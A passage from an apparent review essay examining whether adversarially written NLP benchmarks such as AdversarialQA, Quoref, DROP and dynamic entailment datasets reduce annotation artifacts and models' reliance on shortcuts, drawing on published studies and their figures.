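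Attempts to block one cue can create another, even without human writers. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, studied tests of whether a set of passages contains every step needed to answer a question. The incomplete sets in such tests are made by altering complete ones. When Han and colleagues deleted a passage, simple measures such as length and overlap with the question ranked the original above the altered set 92% of the time. When they instead replaced the name that linked two passages, the figure fell to 57%, close to chance. But the new name looked out of place. On a different dataset, a language model that scored only how probable each passage's text was, with no information about how the passages connected, ranked the original higher 99.7% of the time.

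### What else goes missing

In the first calculation, the benchmark discards 660 questions. The adversary answered 560 of them by following the shortcut and 100 by reading the passage correctly. The selection rule discards both groups because it depends only on whether the answer was right.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept that selecting failures can remove questions with trivial artifacts, but argue that it can also remove all the questions that test a skill the task needs, if the adversary already has that skill. It may also reward new models for being different from the adversary rather than better. If a new model fails on questions that the adversary got right, those failures don't lower its score, because the questions aren't in the test.

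They would rather improve ordinary benchmarks and hold occasional competitions to see which of several systems is hardest to fool. Kiela and colleagues defend the focus on failures, arguing that the worst case matters more than the average when people rely on a system in critical settings. Ideally, they would still combine adversarial questions with ordinary ones, which would restore much of the missing coverage.

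### Why human-written data contains these cues

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a general account of how artifacts arise. They define a competency problem as one in which no feature, such as the presence of a particular word, predicts the answer on its own. In a task with two labels, every word would appear equally often with both. The word "amazing" is more common in favorable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also be used sarcastically.

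Gardner and colleagues model a writer's bias as a tendency to discard examples. The writer thinks of an example from an unbiased stock. If it combines "amazing" with a negative label, the writer rejects it with probability *r* and thinks of another. Positive and negative examples containing the word were equally common at first. All the positive ones survive, but only a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones do, so the proportion with a positive label becomes:

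1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the writer has no bias, half of the examples kept are positive. If the writer rejects half of the negative examples, two thirds are. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles what biased writing produces, not that people think this way. An adversary then discards more examples, which can offset the writers' bias in the features the adversary uses but not in other features.

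Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't help, because the proportion stays at 1 / (2 − *r*) while the evidence for it grows. To detect such a bias, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here *p̂* is the observed proportion of a word's occurrences that carry a given label, *p₀* is the proportion expected without bias, and *n* is the number of occurrences. Suppose a word appears with the positive label 55% of the time instead of the expected 50%. After 100 occurrences, *z* is 1, which could easily be chance, but after 10,000 it is 10, which is extremely unlikely without bias.

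They applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, a very large number of them were associated with one of the three labels. These included ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there", which earlier searches for extreme associations had tended to miss.

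Models learn these slight biases. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input and compared the 50 words most associated with each label to the 50 least associated. The model's probability for the label differed by 8 to 15 percentage points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect in real sentences may differ. The test also needs a fixed set of labels, so for extractive question answering one would have to apply it to a property of the answer, such as whether it is in the first sentence.

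Employing more writers removes individual habits but not shared ones. Gardner and colleagues say shared habits can come from task instructions, and they could plausibly also come from an adversary that every writer faces. Filtering did better in their analysis, where a subset of SNLI that another team had selected for being ambiguous to a model had far fewer biased words than a random subset of the same size.

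However, not every correlation is worth removing. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" can reverse it. Both words fail Gardner and colleagues' criterion, but only the correlation with "pizza" is an artifact in the usual sense. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that words can correlate with labels under conditions that nobody would reasonably call bias, for instance if negation is less common than affirmation. Deciding which correlations are harmful therefore requires knowledge of the task. In reading comprehension, "when" predicts a date because of what the word means, so a benchmark that removed this connection would be a poor test of English.

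### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that one can remove all the harmful correlations anyway. Balancing means adding or removing examples until a feature no longer predicts the label, and they count adversarial filtering as a form of it. They start with a tiny training set for judging sentiment:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
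| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize the four pairs. Given "not very good", it may then answer "positive" because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

Balancing pairs of words as well, the obvious remedy, can destroy what the model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky's example is the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the output alone, but the two together determine it. Adding examples until each pair of input values occurs equally often with both outputs leaves nothing to learn. The same holds for text if every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest example. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing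 removes all the spurious cues and keeps the useful information.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is a good one against expecting a dataset free of artifacts, but a weaker one against adversarial writing. They agree that balancing removes some artifacts and can improve how models generalize. They also assume that nobody adds longer examples after the balancing, but a person writing against a model can always add context. The argument mainly concerns training data. A test doesn't have to teach the task, and someone who knows English could still answer its questions even if no combination of words in it predicted the labels.

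They also describe an arms race in which larger models soon score well on each new dataset by finding subtler cues. On DROP, for example, the best score rose from 47 F1 to 88 within about a year. We can't tell from the rise alone whether the later models had found new shortcuts or become better at arithmetic.

### Varied adversaries and repeated rounds

Using several adversaries can help remove shortcuts that a single adversary doesn't use. Suppose a second adversary relies on first-sentence answers as heavily as the first relies on word overlap, and the benchmark keeps only questions that defeat both. Of the 340 questions that beat the first adversary, 102 had first-sentence answers. The second fails on about 10 of these and 214 of the others, which leaves a smaller benchmark of about 224 questions. The share of first-sentence answers falls from 30% to under 5%, while overlap stays at 21%.

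Kiela and colleagues recommend combining many architectures, each trained with several random seeds, and used two architectures in the fourth round of Adversarial NLI. They admit that such a group can't account for future models and offers no guarantees, but they consider it a reasonable approximation if its members are good enough at the task. A shortcut that none of these models uses still remains in the data.

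Another reply is to retrain the adversary between rounds, which Kiela and colleagues expect to eliminate any model's biases in the long run. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, are less optimistic. In their mathematical setup, each round trains a model, collects a representative sample of its errors and mixes them with the earlier data. If training always produced a model with no errors on its data, no two models in the series would share a mistake, and a majority vote of three of them would always be right.

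If training leaves an error rate of ε, three rounds can reduce the error of the vote to the order of ε², provided the initial data resemble the target. For an ε of 10%, that is around 1%, ignoring constants. More rounds are not guaranteed to improve on that order, because later models may forget what earlier ones learned. In simulations on an image dataset and on SNLI, the error also leveled off above zero. Combining the results of three series of three rounds reduces the error to the order of ε³, but this requires nine rounds of data collection. Shirali and colleagues also assume that annotators find a model's errors in proportion to how often they occur, whereas real annotators may keep repeating one trick. Mislabeled examples are a further problem because they accumulate among the failures.

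Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran twenty rounds of data collection with human writers. The task was to judge whether a passage entails a statement. Some writers had no model to fool, some had a fixed one, and some had one that the researchers retrained after each round. The table compares the scores for two cues with those expected from the label proportions alone.

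| | No adversary | Fixed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment rate when over 90% of the statement's words are in the passage | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Entailment rate overall | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Accuracy of a model given only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the commoner label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

After twenty rounds with a retrained adversary, the advantage from high word overlap had shrunk from about 13 percentage points to 2. It did not reverse, perhaps because Wallace and colleagues paid a bonus for examples that fooled the model but also kept those that didn't. The advantage from seeing only the statement fell only slightly, from about 17 points without an adversary to 15 with a retrained one.

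## Do adversarially written questions contain fewer artifacts?

AdversarialQA's questions share fewer words with their passages than SQuAD's do, and far fewer of them restate the sentence that holds the answer. Both cues remain, though, and tests on other adversarial datasets have found cues that the adversary did little to reduce.

### Word overlap in AdversarialQA

Bartolo and colleagues measured overlap as the longest run of consecutive words that each question shares with its passage. The table gives the average length of these runs in words.

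| Dataset | Longest shared run | Length of answer | Length of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 3.0 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| D(BiDAF) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| D(BERT) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| D(RoBERTa) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

Most of the fall in overlap came with BiDAF, the weakest adversary. Replacing it with RoBERTa reduced the overlap by only another 0.2 words. There may have been little left to remove, since a phrase like "of the" or a person's full name already makes a run of two. The adversary also may not have been the main cause of the fall, because the workers on all three parts received the same training and the same warning about a smart AI, while SQuAD's workers received neither. Only the small differences among the three parts isolate the effect of the choice of adversary.

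Individual questions can also have runs much longer than the average of about two. Bartolo and colleagues published the adversarially written question "Who was an important early figure in the Islamic revival in India?" The sentence containing the answer describes Sayyid Abul Ala Maududi as an early twentieth-century "figure in the Islamic revival in India", which matches seven consecutive words of the question. Word matching should have been enough to answer this question, but the adversary still got it wrong.

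Shared words are an artifact only if they lead to the answer, and the length of the longest run of shared words doesn't show whether they do. The question about the family that Tamara de Lempicka married into shares a run of five words with its passage ("represented the Art Deco style"), which is longer than the average for SQuAD, but those words come from a sentence that doesn't contain the answer. A more useful figure would be how often the answer is in the sentence most similar to the question. Sugawara and colleagues put this at 76.3% for SQuAD. Bartolo and colleagues don't give a figure for AdversarialQA, although they report that all three models did worse on questions with less overlap.

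The answers also became longer, and the scoring rule may have encouraged this. Suppose a worker highlights five words and the adversary marks only the most important one. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/5, so F1 is 0.33 and the worker wins. If the worker had highlighted two words, the same response would have scored 0.67 and the adversary would have won. Workers were told to highlight the shortest correct span, which should have limited this, but a longer span could help them win.

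### What the questions require

Bartolo and colleagues labeled 100 questions from each dataset by what a reader has to do to answer them, giving each question up to three of 13 possible labels. They labeled a question "explicit" if the passage states the answer in nearly the same words as the question. In SQuAD, 57% of the sampled questions were explicit, compared with 8% in D(BiDAF).

With only 100 questions per set, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for the 57% figure and about five for the 8% figure, so the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The small categories are less reliable. The sample had one comparison question from D(BERT) and three from D(RoBERTa), too few to show a difference. The labels are also a matter of judgment. Bartolo and colleagues devised the list because they knew of no accepted one, and they don't report how often two people would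 choose the same labels.

People wrote the questions in Natural Questions without seeing the passages, yet 42% of the sampled questions were explicit. They couldn't copy the passages' wording, but they often happened to use the same words. Writing questions against a model seems to have reduced literal restatement much more than hiding the passage did.

Paraphrase questions mostly replaced the explicit ones. The rest of the replacements need outside knowledge or several steps of inference, and these became more common as the adversary improved. Some of the new questions still share key words with the passage. One passage mentions "Seamans' establishment of an ad-hoc committee", and the question is "Who created the ad-hoc committee?" This counts as paraphrase because the reader has to connect "created" with "establishment", but a model that searches for "ad-hoc committee" will land next to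 the answer without making that connection. The fall from 57% to 8% therefore overstates how many questions became immune to word matching.

A question that requires outside knowledge could be answerable without the passage. Bartolo and colleagues give the example of a question asking which musician appeared in the film *Stormy Monday*. The passage lists four actors, and the reader has to know that Sting is a musician. Matching words between the question and the passage wouldn't find the answer, but someone who already knows the film could give it.

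The adversarial sets have fewer questions starting with "when", "how" and "in" than SQuAD, and more with "which", "where" and "why". Fewer answers are dates, names or numbers, and more are common noun phrases or verb phrases. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the change in answers to the models' skill at matching answer types. This makes sense, because a worker paid to beat the model will soon stop asking "when" questions about passages with a single date. Answer-type matching then applies to fewer questions, but it probably works just as well on those that remain.

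### Can a model answer without the passage?

Bartolo and colleagues ran no partial-input baseline on AdversarialQA. Others have since tested models on its questions without the passages. Nobody appears to have published a test of models given only the passages.

In *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) trained several models on SQuAD and AdversarialQA and then withheld the passages. The models write out an answer instead of marking a span, which avoids the problem with Kaushik and Lipton's question-only test, where the model had to find its answer in gibberish. The scores are percentages of exact matches (EM).

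| Model | SQuAD, no passage | SQuAD, with passage | AdversarialQA, no passage | AdversarialQA, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 0.3 | 72.6 | 2.9 | 21.4 |
| T5-Base | 0.9 | 78.4 | 4.2 | 28.8 |
| BART | 0.9 | 65.4 | 4.1 | 23.0 |

Without the passage, all three models scored higher on AdversarialQA than on SQuAD, even though they scored far lower on AdversarialQA when given the passage. T5-Base's score without the passage was about a seventh of its score with it on AdversarialQA, and about a ninetieth on SQuAD. The scores without the passage were still tiny on both datasets. Shaier and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which scored 5.9 on AdversarialQA and 8.7 on SQuAD without passages. These results are hard to interpret because GPT-4 scored only 8.0 and 13.4 with passages. Its answers were probably often right but worded differently from the reference answers.

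Comparison questions may explain part of the gap. For example, "Is Warsaw closer to the Baltic Sea or Berlin, Germany?" contains both candidate answers, so a guess between them is right half the time. About 5% of the labeled questions across the three parts of AdversarialQA were comparisons. If all of them contained both candidate answers, guessing would add about 2.5 points, compared with T5-Base's gap of 3.3 points.

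However, comparisons can't explain the results in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), because it covers only D(RoBERTa), where comparisons are rare. Without the passage, four versions of OLMo, an open language model, correctly answered between 2.1% and 12.5% of D(RoBERTa)'s questions, compared with 2.4% to 5.8% of SQuAD's. Three of the four scored higher on D(RoBERTa), two of them more than twice as high.

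These models had no special training on either dataset, so much of their success may come from general knowledge. Recalling a fact from Wikipedia doesn't exploit an artifact, because it doesn't depend on how people wrote the question. The tests can't separate recall from the use of cues in the wording. They do show that adversarial writing didn't make the passage more necessary than it was in SQuAD, and may have made it slightly less so. SQuAD's question-only scores were already close to zero, so adversarial writing had almost no room to lower them.

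### DROP's comparison questions

Dua and colleagues ran partial-input baselines on DROP, a dataset of questions about arithmetic and comparison. QANet scored 30.4 F1 on the development set with the full input, 8.1 with only the question and 2.3 with only the passage. A baseline that always gave the three most common answers for the question word scored 1.4. Dua and colleagues took the low baseline scores as a hopeful sign that DROP's biases were small.

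But the question-only model could answer only by selecting words from the question, and 62% of the answers are numbers, which usually don't appear there. It couldn't guess "2" for a question about how many field goals someone kicked, even if "2" was by far the most likely answer.

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, tested six models that could produce numbers. They selected 6,848 development questions that involved numbers or comparisons and replaced each passage with an irrelevant one. The models still scored between 10 and 17 F1. They did especially well on comparisons, some of which hardly need a passage. For example, anyone who knows what a household is can tell whether there are more households or people.

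NAQANet, the model that Dua and colleagues built for DROP, answered 635 of the 998 comparison questions correctly when given the right passages. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave it random passages, it still got 97.8% of those 635 right. That is 62% of all the comparison questions, compared with about 50% for guessing between two options. The questions therefore contain a real but not very strong cue, and NAQANet seems to have relied on little else. NumNet+, a later model, answered 807 correctly with the right passages but only 22% of those with random ones, so it evidently did use the passages.

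DROP's adversary, BiDAF, could have contributed to the cue. If BiDAF tended to choose the option named last in the question, for instance, most of the questions workers could submit would have been ones where the other option was right. This is conjecture, but one would expect keeping only the questions a model gets wrong to produce this kind of reversed cue.

Other cues come from repetition in the passages and answers. Many of the passages are football reports or census summaries, which closely resemble each other, and the five most common answers cover almost 20% of the data. In one test, NeRd, another of the six models, saw only the first two words of each question. It correctly answered 17.8% of the questions whose answer was among the ten most common, and 4.2% of the rest. BiDAF could only mark spans of the passage, so it did little to screen out this cue.

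### Quoref's main characters

Quoref's passages contain strong cues to the answers, even without the questions. When Dasigi and colleagues trained BERT on the passages alone, it scored 29.3 F1 on the test set, compared with 66.4 when it had both. On SQuAD, the passage-only QANet that Kaushik and Lipton tested scored 14.8. BERT is a better model than QANet, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that Quoref's adversary reduced this kind of artifact.

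Without the question, BERT almost always answered with the entity mentioned most often in the paragraph. Quoref's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, and about 40% are film plots, which tend to have a main character. The full model also appeared to benefit from this pattern. The first or most frequent entity in the paragraph was the answer to 51% of the questions it got right, compared with 12% of those it got wrong.

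Quoref's adversary was the same version of BERT, trained on SQuAD instead of Quoref. Few SQuAD questions ask which character did something, so training on SQuAD would have done little to teach the model to answer with the main character's name. If the model didn't use that cue, its mistakes could not have led workers to avoid questions that the cue answers.

*Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* tested Quoref for five cues and compared it with two datasets made without an adversary. For one, a computer science student wrote 200 new questions about Quoref's passages. The guidelines required each question to connect two expressions from different sentences, and favored passages with many names and pronouns. For the other, a program generated questions from CoNLL-2012, a standard collection of texts, using annotators' markings of which expressions refer to the same thing.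 The table shows the percentage of questions that each cue solves.

| Cue | Quoref | 200 new questions | CoNLL-2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen person's name | 9.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Passage only | 21.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Passage and question word | 23.0 | 13.6 | 13.1 |
| Answer is in the sentence most similar to the question | 28.7 | 24.5 | 21.4 |
| Training on single sentences | 50.7 | 35.4 | 9.9 |

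Only 28.7% of Quoref's answers are in the sentence most similar to the question, compared with 76.3% of SQuAD's. The two studies measured similarity differently, but such a large gap probably reflects a real reduction in the cue. It is unclear how much the adversary contributed, because Quoref's workers were also told to write questions that connect separate expressions. The student wrote questions with similar instructions and no adversary, and the percentage was slightly lower.

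The model in the last row was trained on single sentences so that it couldn't learn from Quoref to connect expressions across sentences. At test time it received the whole passage and still answered half the questions. This result may exaggerate the artifact, because the model could have learned to resolve pronouns during pre-training.

All five cues were weaker in the student's questions than in Quoref, which suggests that good guidelines can reduce artifacts more than an adversary can. But the comparison favors the student's questions. One person wrote all of them, so they may have artifacts of their own that nobody looked for. And 200 questions are too few to train on, so the models presumably learned their cues from Quoref and would have missed any specific to the new set.

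### Twenty rounds with and without an adversary

None of these comparisons isolates the adversary's effect, because the datasets also differ in their writers, instructions and passages. A twenty-round experiment on textual entailment by Wallace, Williams and colleagues isolates that effect. In their task, if a biographical passage about Michael Faraday says his mother was called Margaret, it entails that statement but not the statement that she was called Jane.

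The researchers chose ten passages from old books on Project Gutenberg, on subjects from sound to yellow fever. Crowdworkers wrote ten statements at a time about one passage, some entailed by it and some not. The researchers collected 550 statements per round in each of three conditions: no model, a fixed model and an updated model. The fixed model was a RoBERTa already trained on three large entailment datasets. The updated model started out the same, but the researchers trained it further after every round on everything collected so far.

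No worker took part in more than one condition, and the three conditions ran in parallel at the same times of day. Other workers then labeled each statement without seeing the original label. A statement was kept if the first three labelers agreed, or if four out of five did. This left about 7,700 statements from the condition without a model, 7,100 from the one with a fixed model and 6,900 from the one with an updated model.

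The updated model became harder to fool over the rounds, and the statements became more elaborate. In round 20, one worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker facing the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". Both statements are true according to the passage, but the model got the second one wrong.

| | No model | Fixed | Updated |
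|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different word pairs used | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |

The similarity score measures shared word sequences, so lower scores mean more variety. The statements written against the fixed model were no more varied than ordinary ones by this measure, possibly because workers kept reusing tricks that worked. Updating the model made the statements more varied.

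In the updated condition, most of the link between high word overlap and entailment disappeared, but a model given only the statement kept most of its advantage over guessing. Twenty rounds of updates did no more to remove the cues in the statements alone than keeping the model fixed did.

The design may make the statement-only artifact look larger than it is. Every statement in the training and validation data is about one of the same ten passages, so a model that never sees the passages can still learn their contents from thousands of statements. If several true statements mention Faraday's aunts and uncles, the model can judge a new one about his relatives. An adversary can't remove this source of accuracy as long as people keep writing about the same passages.

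### Did the cleaner data produce better models?

To compare the data as training material, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 test statements without a model. They dropped the 21 for which fewer than ten of 15 crowdworkers chose the intended label. People answered the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

Ordinary data, collected without a model, produced the most accurate models for the first four rounds, but then its accuracy leveled off and its advantage disappeared. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the updated condition's data was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary data gave an accuracy of about 79%. The fixed condition came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. An adversarial statement cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary one,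 but Wallace, Williams and colleagues argue that it was worth the price because buying more ordinary data had stopped helping.

The benefit extended to ALBERT, a different pre-trained model, which reached 83.1% with the data collected without a model, 84.6% with data from the fixed condition and 85.8% with data from the updated condition. The gap was smaller than for RoBERTa, as expected if some of the statements exploited RoBERTa's particular weaknesses.

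But the benefit did not extend beyond the ten passages. The researchers tested their RoBERTa models on part of MNLI, a large general entailment dataset, and on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap and similar shortcuts. Models from all three conditions scored about the same as the original model, which had seen none of the new data. The HANS result is disappointing because overlap was the cue that the updated condition had reduced the most. Fewer artifacts in the data did not by themselves make the models less reliant on them, though 7,000 statements may have been too few to undo what the models had learned from much larger datasets earlier in training.

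### Overlap with old clues in Quizbowl

In another experiment, the writers had much more information about the adversary, and word overlap still didn't fall. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited writers from Quizbowl, a trivia competition between school and university teams. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues ordered from hardest to easiest, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

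The task has no passage, and a program learns from old questions, so the corresponding artifact is a clue that resembles one in an old question. For example, "martensite" appears only in questions whose answer is "steel", so a program can learn to answer "steel" whenever the word appears, without knowing anything about metals.

Writers saw the adversary's top five guesses as they typed, and the interface highlighted the words that had led to them. In one case, the adversary answered Brahms correctly from the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", but got it wrong when the writer gave the title in German. Writers could also give up and submit a question that the adversary answered, since the only incentive was a prize for questions used in live matches. 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 against a search engine that matched words and 406 against a neural network.

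The researchers then measured how much of each question also appeared in old questions with the same answer.

| | Adversarial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words found in old questions | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Share of word pairs found in old questions | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Longest shared run, in words | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| Share of names found in old questions | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Overlap in single words and word pairs was slightly higher in the adversarial questions, and the longest shared run of words was about the same length. Run length is probably not a very good measure here, because questions tend to include stock phrases such as "For 10 points, name this". Still, these results don't support the idea that writers beat the adversary by avoiding familiar wording in general.

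The writers avoided familiar names. The overlap in names fell to 0.35 in questions written against the search engine, but only to 0.44 in those written against the neural network. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the search engine depends more on specific words, while the neural network is more sensitive to phrasing. The writers changed whatever the system they were writing against relied on, which was often a small part of the question.

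In a sample of 100 questions, 38 paraphrased old clues, 26 used clues that were new to the models, and 25 required several steps of reasoning (a question could be in more than one category). New clues make a question harder for a model but don't necessarily require more understanding, because a model that has never encountered a fact fails for lack of knowledge.

The adversarial quizbowl questions were not harder for people. In a test with intermediate and expert players, accuracy was 89.7% on 60 adversarial questions and 84.2% on 60 ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Players also answered the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6% of the text remaining, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones. In AdversarialQA, by contrast, human F1 fell from 78.5 on D(BiDAF)'s test set to 73.7 on D(RoBERTa)'s. The quizbowl writers were experienced and wanted their questions to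 work in a real match, which may have kept them from making the questions obscure.

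## Do models trained on these questions rely less on shortcuts, and does a high score on them show it?

Training on AdversarialQA makes a model slightly less reliant on SQuAD's shortcuts than training on SQuAD does, but the model still uses several of them. Scores on AdversarialQA rank models roughly by how much they rely on shortcuts, though scores on SQuAD do so about as well. Both findings come from Štefánik and colleagues, who measured reliance by how much a model's accuracy falls on questions that a shortcut can't solve.

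The AdversarialQA in the paper is the 2020 dataset, although it cites Jia and Liang. The paper's list of data sources links to the Hugging Face repository UCLNLP/adversarial_qa. That repository had a loading script that cites Bartolo and colleagues, which albertvillanova deleted in *Convert dataset to Parquet*, a change to the repository's file format.

### Calculating shortcut reliance

Suppose a shortcut solves 600 of the 1,000 questions in a test. A model answers 540 of those correctly (90%) and 320 of the other 400 (80%). Its accuracy is 10 points lower on the questions the shortcut doesn't solve, and dividing that difference by the 90% gives a shortcut reliance of 11%.

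Štefánik and colleagues report a more conservative figure, using a program by Mikula and colleagues that draws 100 random samples of 800 questions from each side and scores the model on each sample. In this example, chance would move the 90% score by about two points either way and the 80% score by about three. The program counts only the distance from the bottom of the upper range (88%) to the top of the lower one (83%), so the reported reliance would be about 6%. A real gap of four points would be reported as zero. The published figures are therefore low estimates, and a zero doesn't show that a model ignores the shortcut.

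The measure covers five shortcuts. The last column gives the range across ten models trained on SQuAD.

| Shortcut | Rule | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Question-word distance | Pick an answer close to a word from the question | 4.1–11.6% |
| Entity match | Pick the first name, place or other entity of the type the question asks for | 1.1–3.7% |
| Keyword match | Pick an answer that shares rare words with the question | 0.2–3.6% |
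| Shared words | Pick an answer that contains words from the question | 0.1–1.5% |
| Answer length | Pick an answer of a typical length, usually a few words | 10.2–16.8% |

The program splits the questions at a cut-off instead of applying these rules directly. For question-word distance, the cut-off is seven words, which puts 1,651 of SQuAD's 10,570 development questions on the harder side. For entity match, the program counts the entities of the right type in the passage, since a passage with several leaves more room for error. The split matches the rule least closely for shared words, because the program counts words that the question shares with the whole passage, while Štefánik and colleagues define the shortcut by words in the answer.

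### Training on AdversarialQA

Štefánik and colleagues trained the large version of RoBERTa separately on six datasets and measured how much each model relied on shortcuts when answering SQuAD's development questions. Average reliance was 2.79% after training on AdversarialQA, 3.09% on NewsQA (questions about news articles), 3.17% on SQuAD and 3.22% on Natural Questions. It was far higher after training on TriviaQA (15.28%) and SearchQA (16.21%), which both use trivia questions.

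AdversarialQA gave the lowest figure, but only 12% below SQuAD's. The researchers seem to have trained one model per dataset, and they give no margin of error for these averages. The paper is also inconsistent about the SQuAD-trained RoBERTa, which averages 3.93% over the five shortcuts in the detailed results rather than 3.17%. The lower figure may include two weaker shortcuts, since the text mentions seven at one point. The comparison between datasets still holds if all six averages use the same list, but the unexplained difference between the two SQuAD figures is twice as large as AdversarialQA's advantage. The AdversarialQA model's reliance was still significant on three of the seven shortcuts.

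Reliance on one shortcut also changed more than the averages suggest. Mikula and colleagues had earlier trained the same kind of RoBERTa model on four of these datasets and published the gap for each cue, in EM points, along with the gaps for human annotators.

| Cue | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 10.9 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 43.2 | 13.6 |
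| Question-word distance | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Keyword match | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Entity match | 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Shared words | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Average, with two position cues | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 2.2 |

The gap for question-word distance fell by almost two thirds, from 4.8 points to 1.7, as one would hope from questions written to share fewer words with their passages. The overall average barely moved because the answer-length gap dominates it, and that gap rose slightly. People show the same answer-length gap, so a model shouldn't be expected to close it. By including it in their average, Štefánik and colleagues probably understate AdversarialQA's benefit.

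Mikula and colleagues conclude that AdversarialQA was the only alternative training set to reduce every gap that exceeded the human level. Natural Questions, for example, removed the keyword gap but greatly widened the entity gap.

However, they also warn that a gap can shrink because a model gets worse at the easy questions, and that happened here. When the answer was far from any question word, the SQuAD-trained model scored 82.4 EM and the AdversarialQA-trained model scored 80.1. Adding each model's gap to its score gives roughly 87 and 82 on the easier questions. The AdversarialQA-trained model therefore scored about five points lower where the shortcut works and about two points lower where it fails, so its smaller gap doesn't reflect any improvement on the harder questions.

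Some loss of accuracy was expected, because one model had trained on SQuAD's questions and the other on different ones. Lower accuracy also doesn't automatically close a gap, since the model trained on Natural Questions scored only 71.6 on the harder side and still had a gap of 3.6. The AdversarialQA result is therefore probably a real reduction in reliance on shortcuts, but a weak one for a user, who would want more correct answers to the hard questions.

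All of these measurements use SQuAD's questions, so they test for shortcuts that are useful on SQuAD. A model could have learned new shortcuts from AdversarialQA, such as relying on its question writers' habits, without the program detecting them. Mikula and colleagues also chose the cut-offs that produced the widest gaps for a SQuAD-trained model. They note that other cut-offs might reveal wider gaps for models trained on other data, so the comparison may make AdversarialQA look slightly better than it is.

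### Why reliance can survive a cleaner training set

If a model learns shortcuts only because they solve most of its training questions, changing the mix of questions should be enough to stop it from learning them. Shinoda and colleagues tested this with BERT and training sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions. They varied the share of questions that a given shortcut couldn't solve, from none to all, then compared the model's scores on questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it didn't.

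For answer position, the two scores were equal when 70% of the training questions had answers outside the first sentence. Above that proportion, the model did worse on questions with answers in the first sentence. One would expect this over-correction if the model had learned a new shortcut of avoiding the first sentence.

For word matching and type matching, however, BERT did better on the questions that the shortcut could solve at almost every mix. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the proportions is not enough for these two shortcuts, and that developers may also need to change how they train the model. Adversarial collection works mainly by changing the proportions, which may be why the model trained on AdversarialQA still relied on shortcuts to some extent.

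Another possible explanation for the remaining gap is that questions with a lot of word overlap are easier. Shinoda and colleagues did not score people on the same split, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. In Mikula and colleagues' study, distance from the question words made almost no difference to human scores, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap, though they split the questions differently.

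Shinoda and colleagues also measured how easily models learn each shortcut. They took 1,400 SQuAD questions that only one of three shortcuts could solve and gave them to a model in portions. The model predicted the answers to each portion before training on it. Each correct answer added −log₂ *p* bits to a total, where *p* was the probability the model gave that answer. A probability of one half added one bit, and one eighth added three. The total is lower when the model learns the shortcut quickly.

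| Model | Position | Word matching | Type matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.65 kbit | 4.94 kbit | 5.75 kbit |
| RoBERTa | 4.22 kbit | 3.73 kbit | 4.52 kbit |

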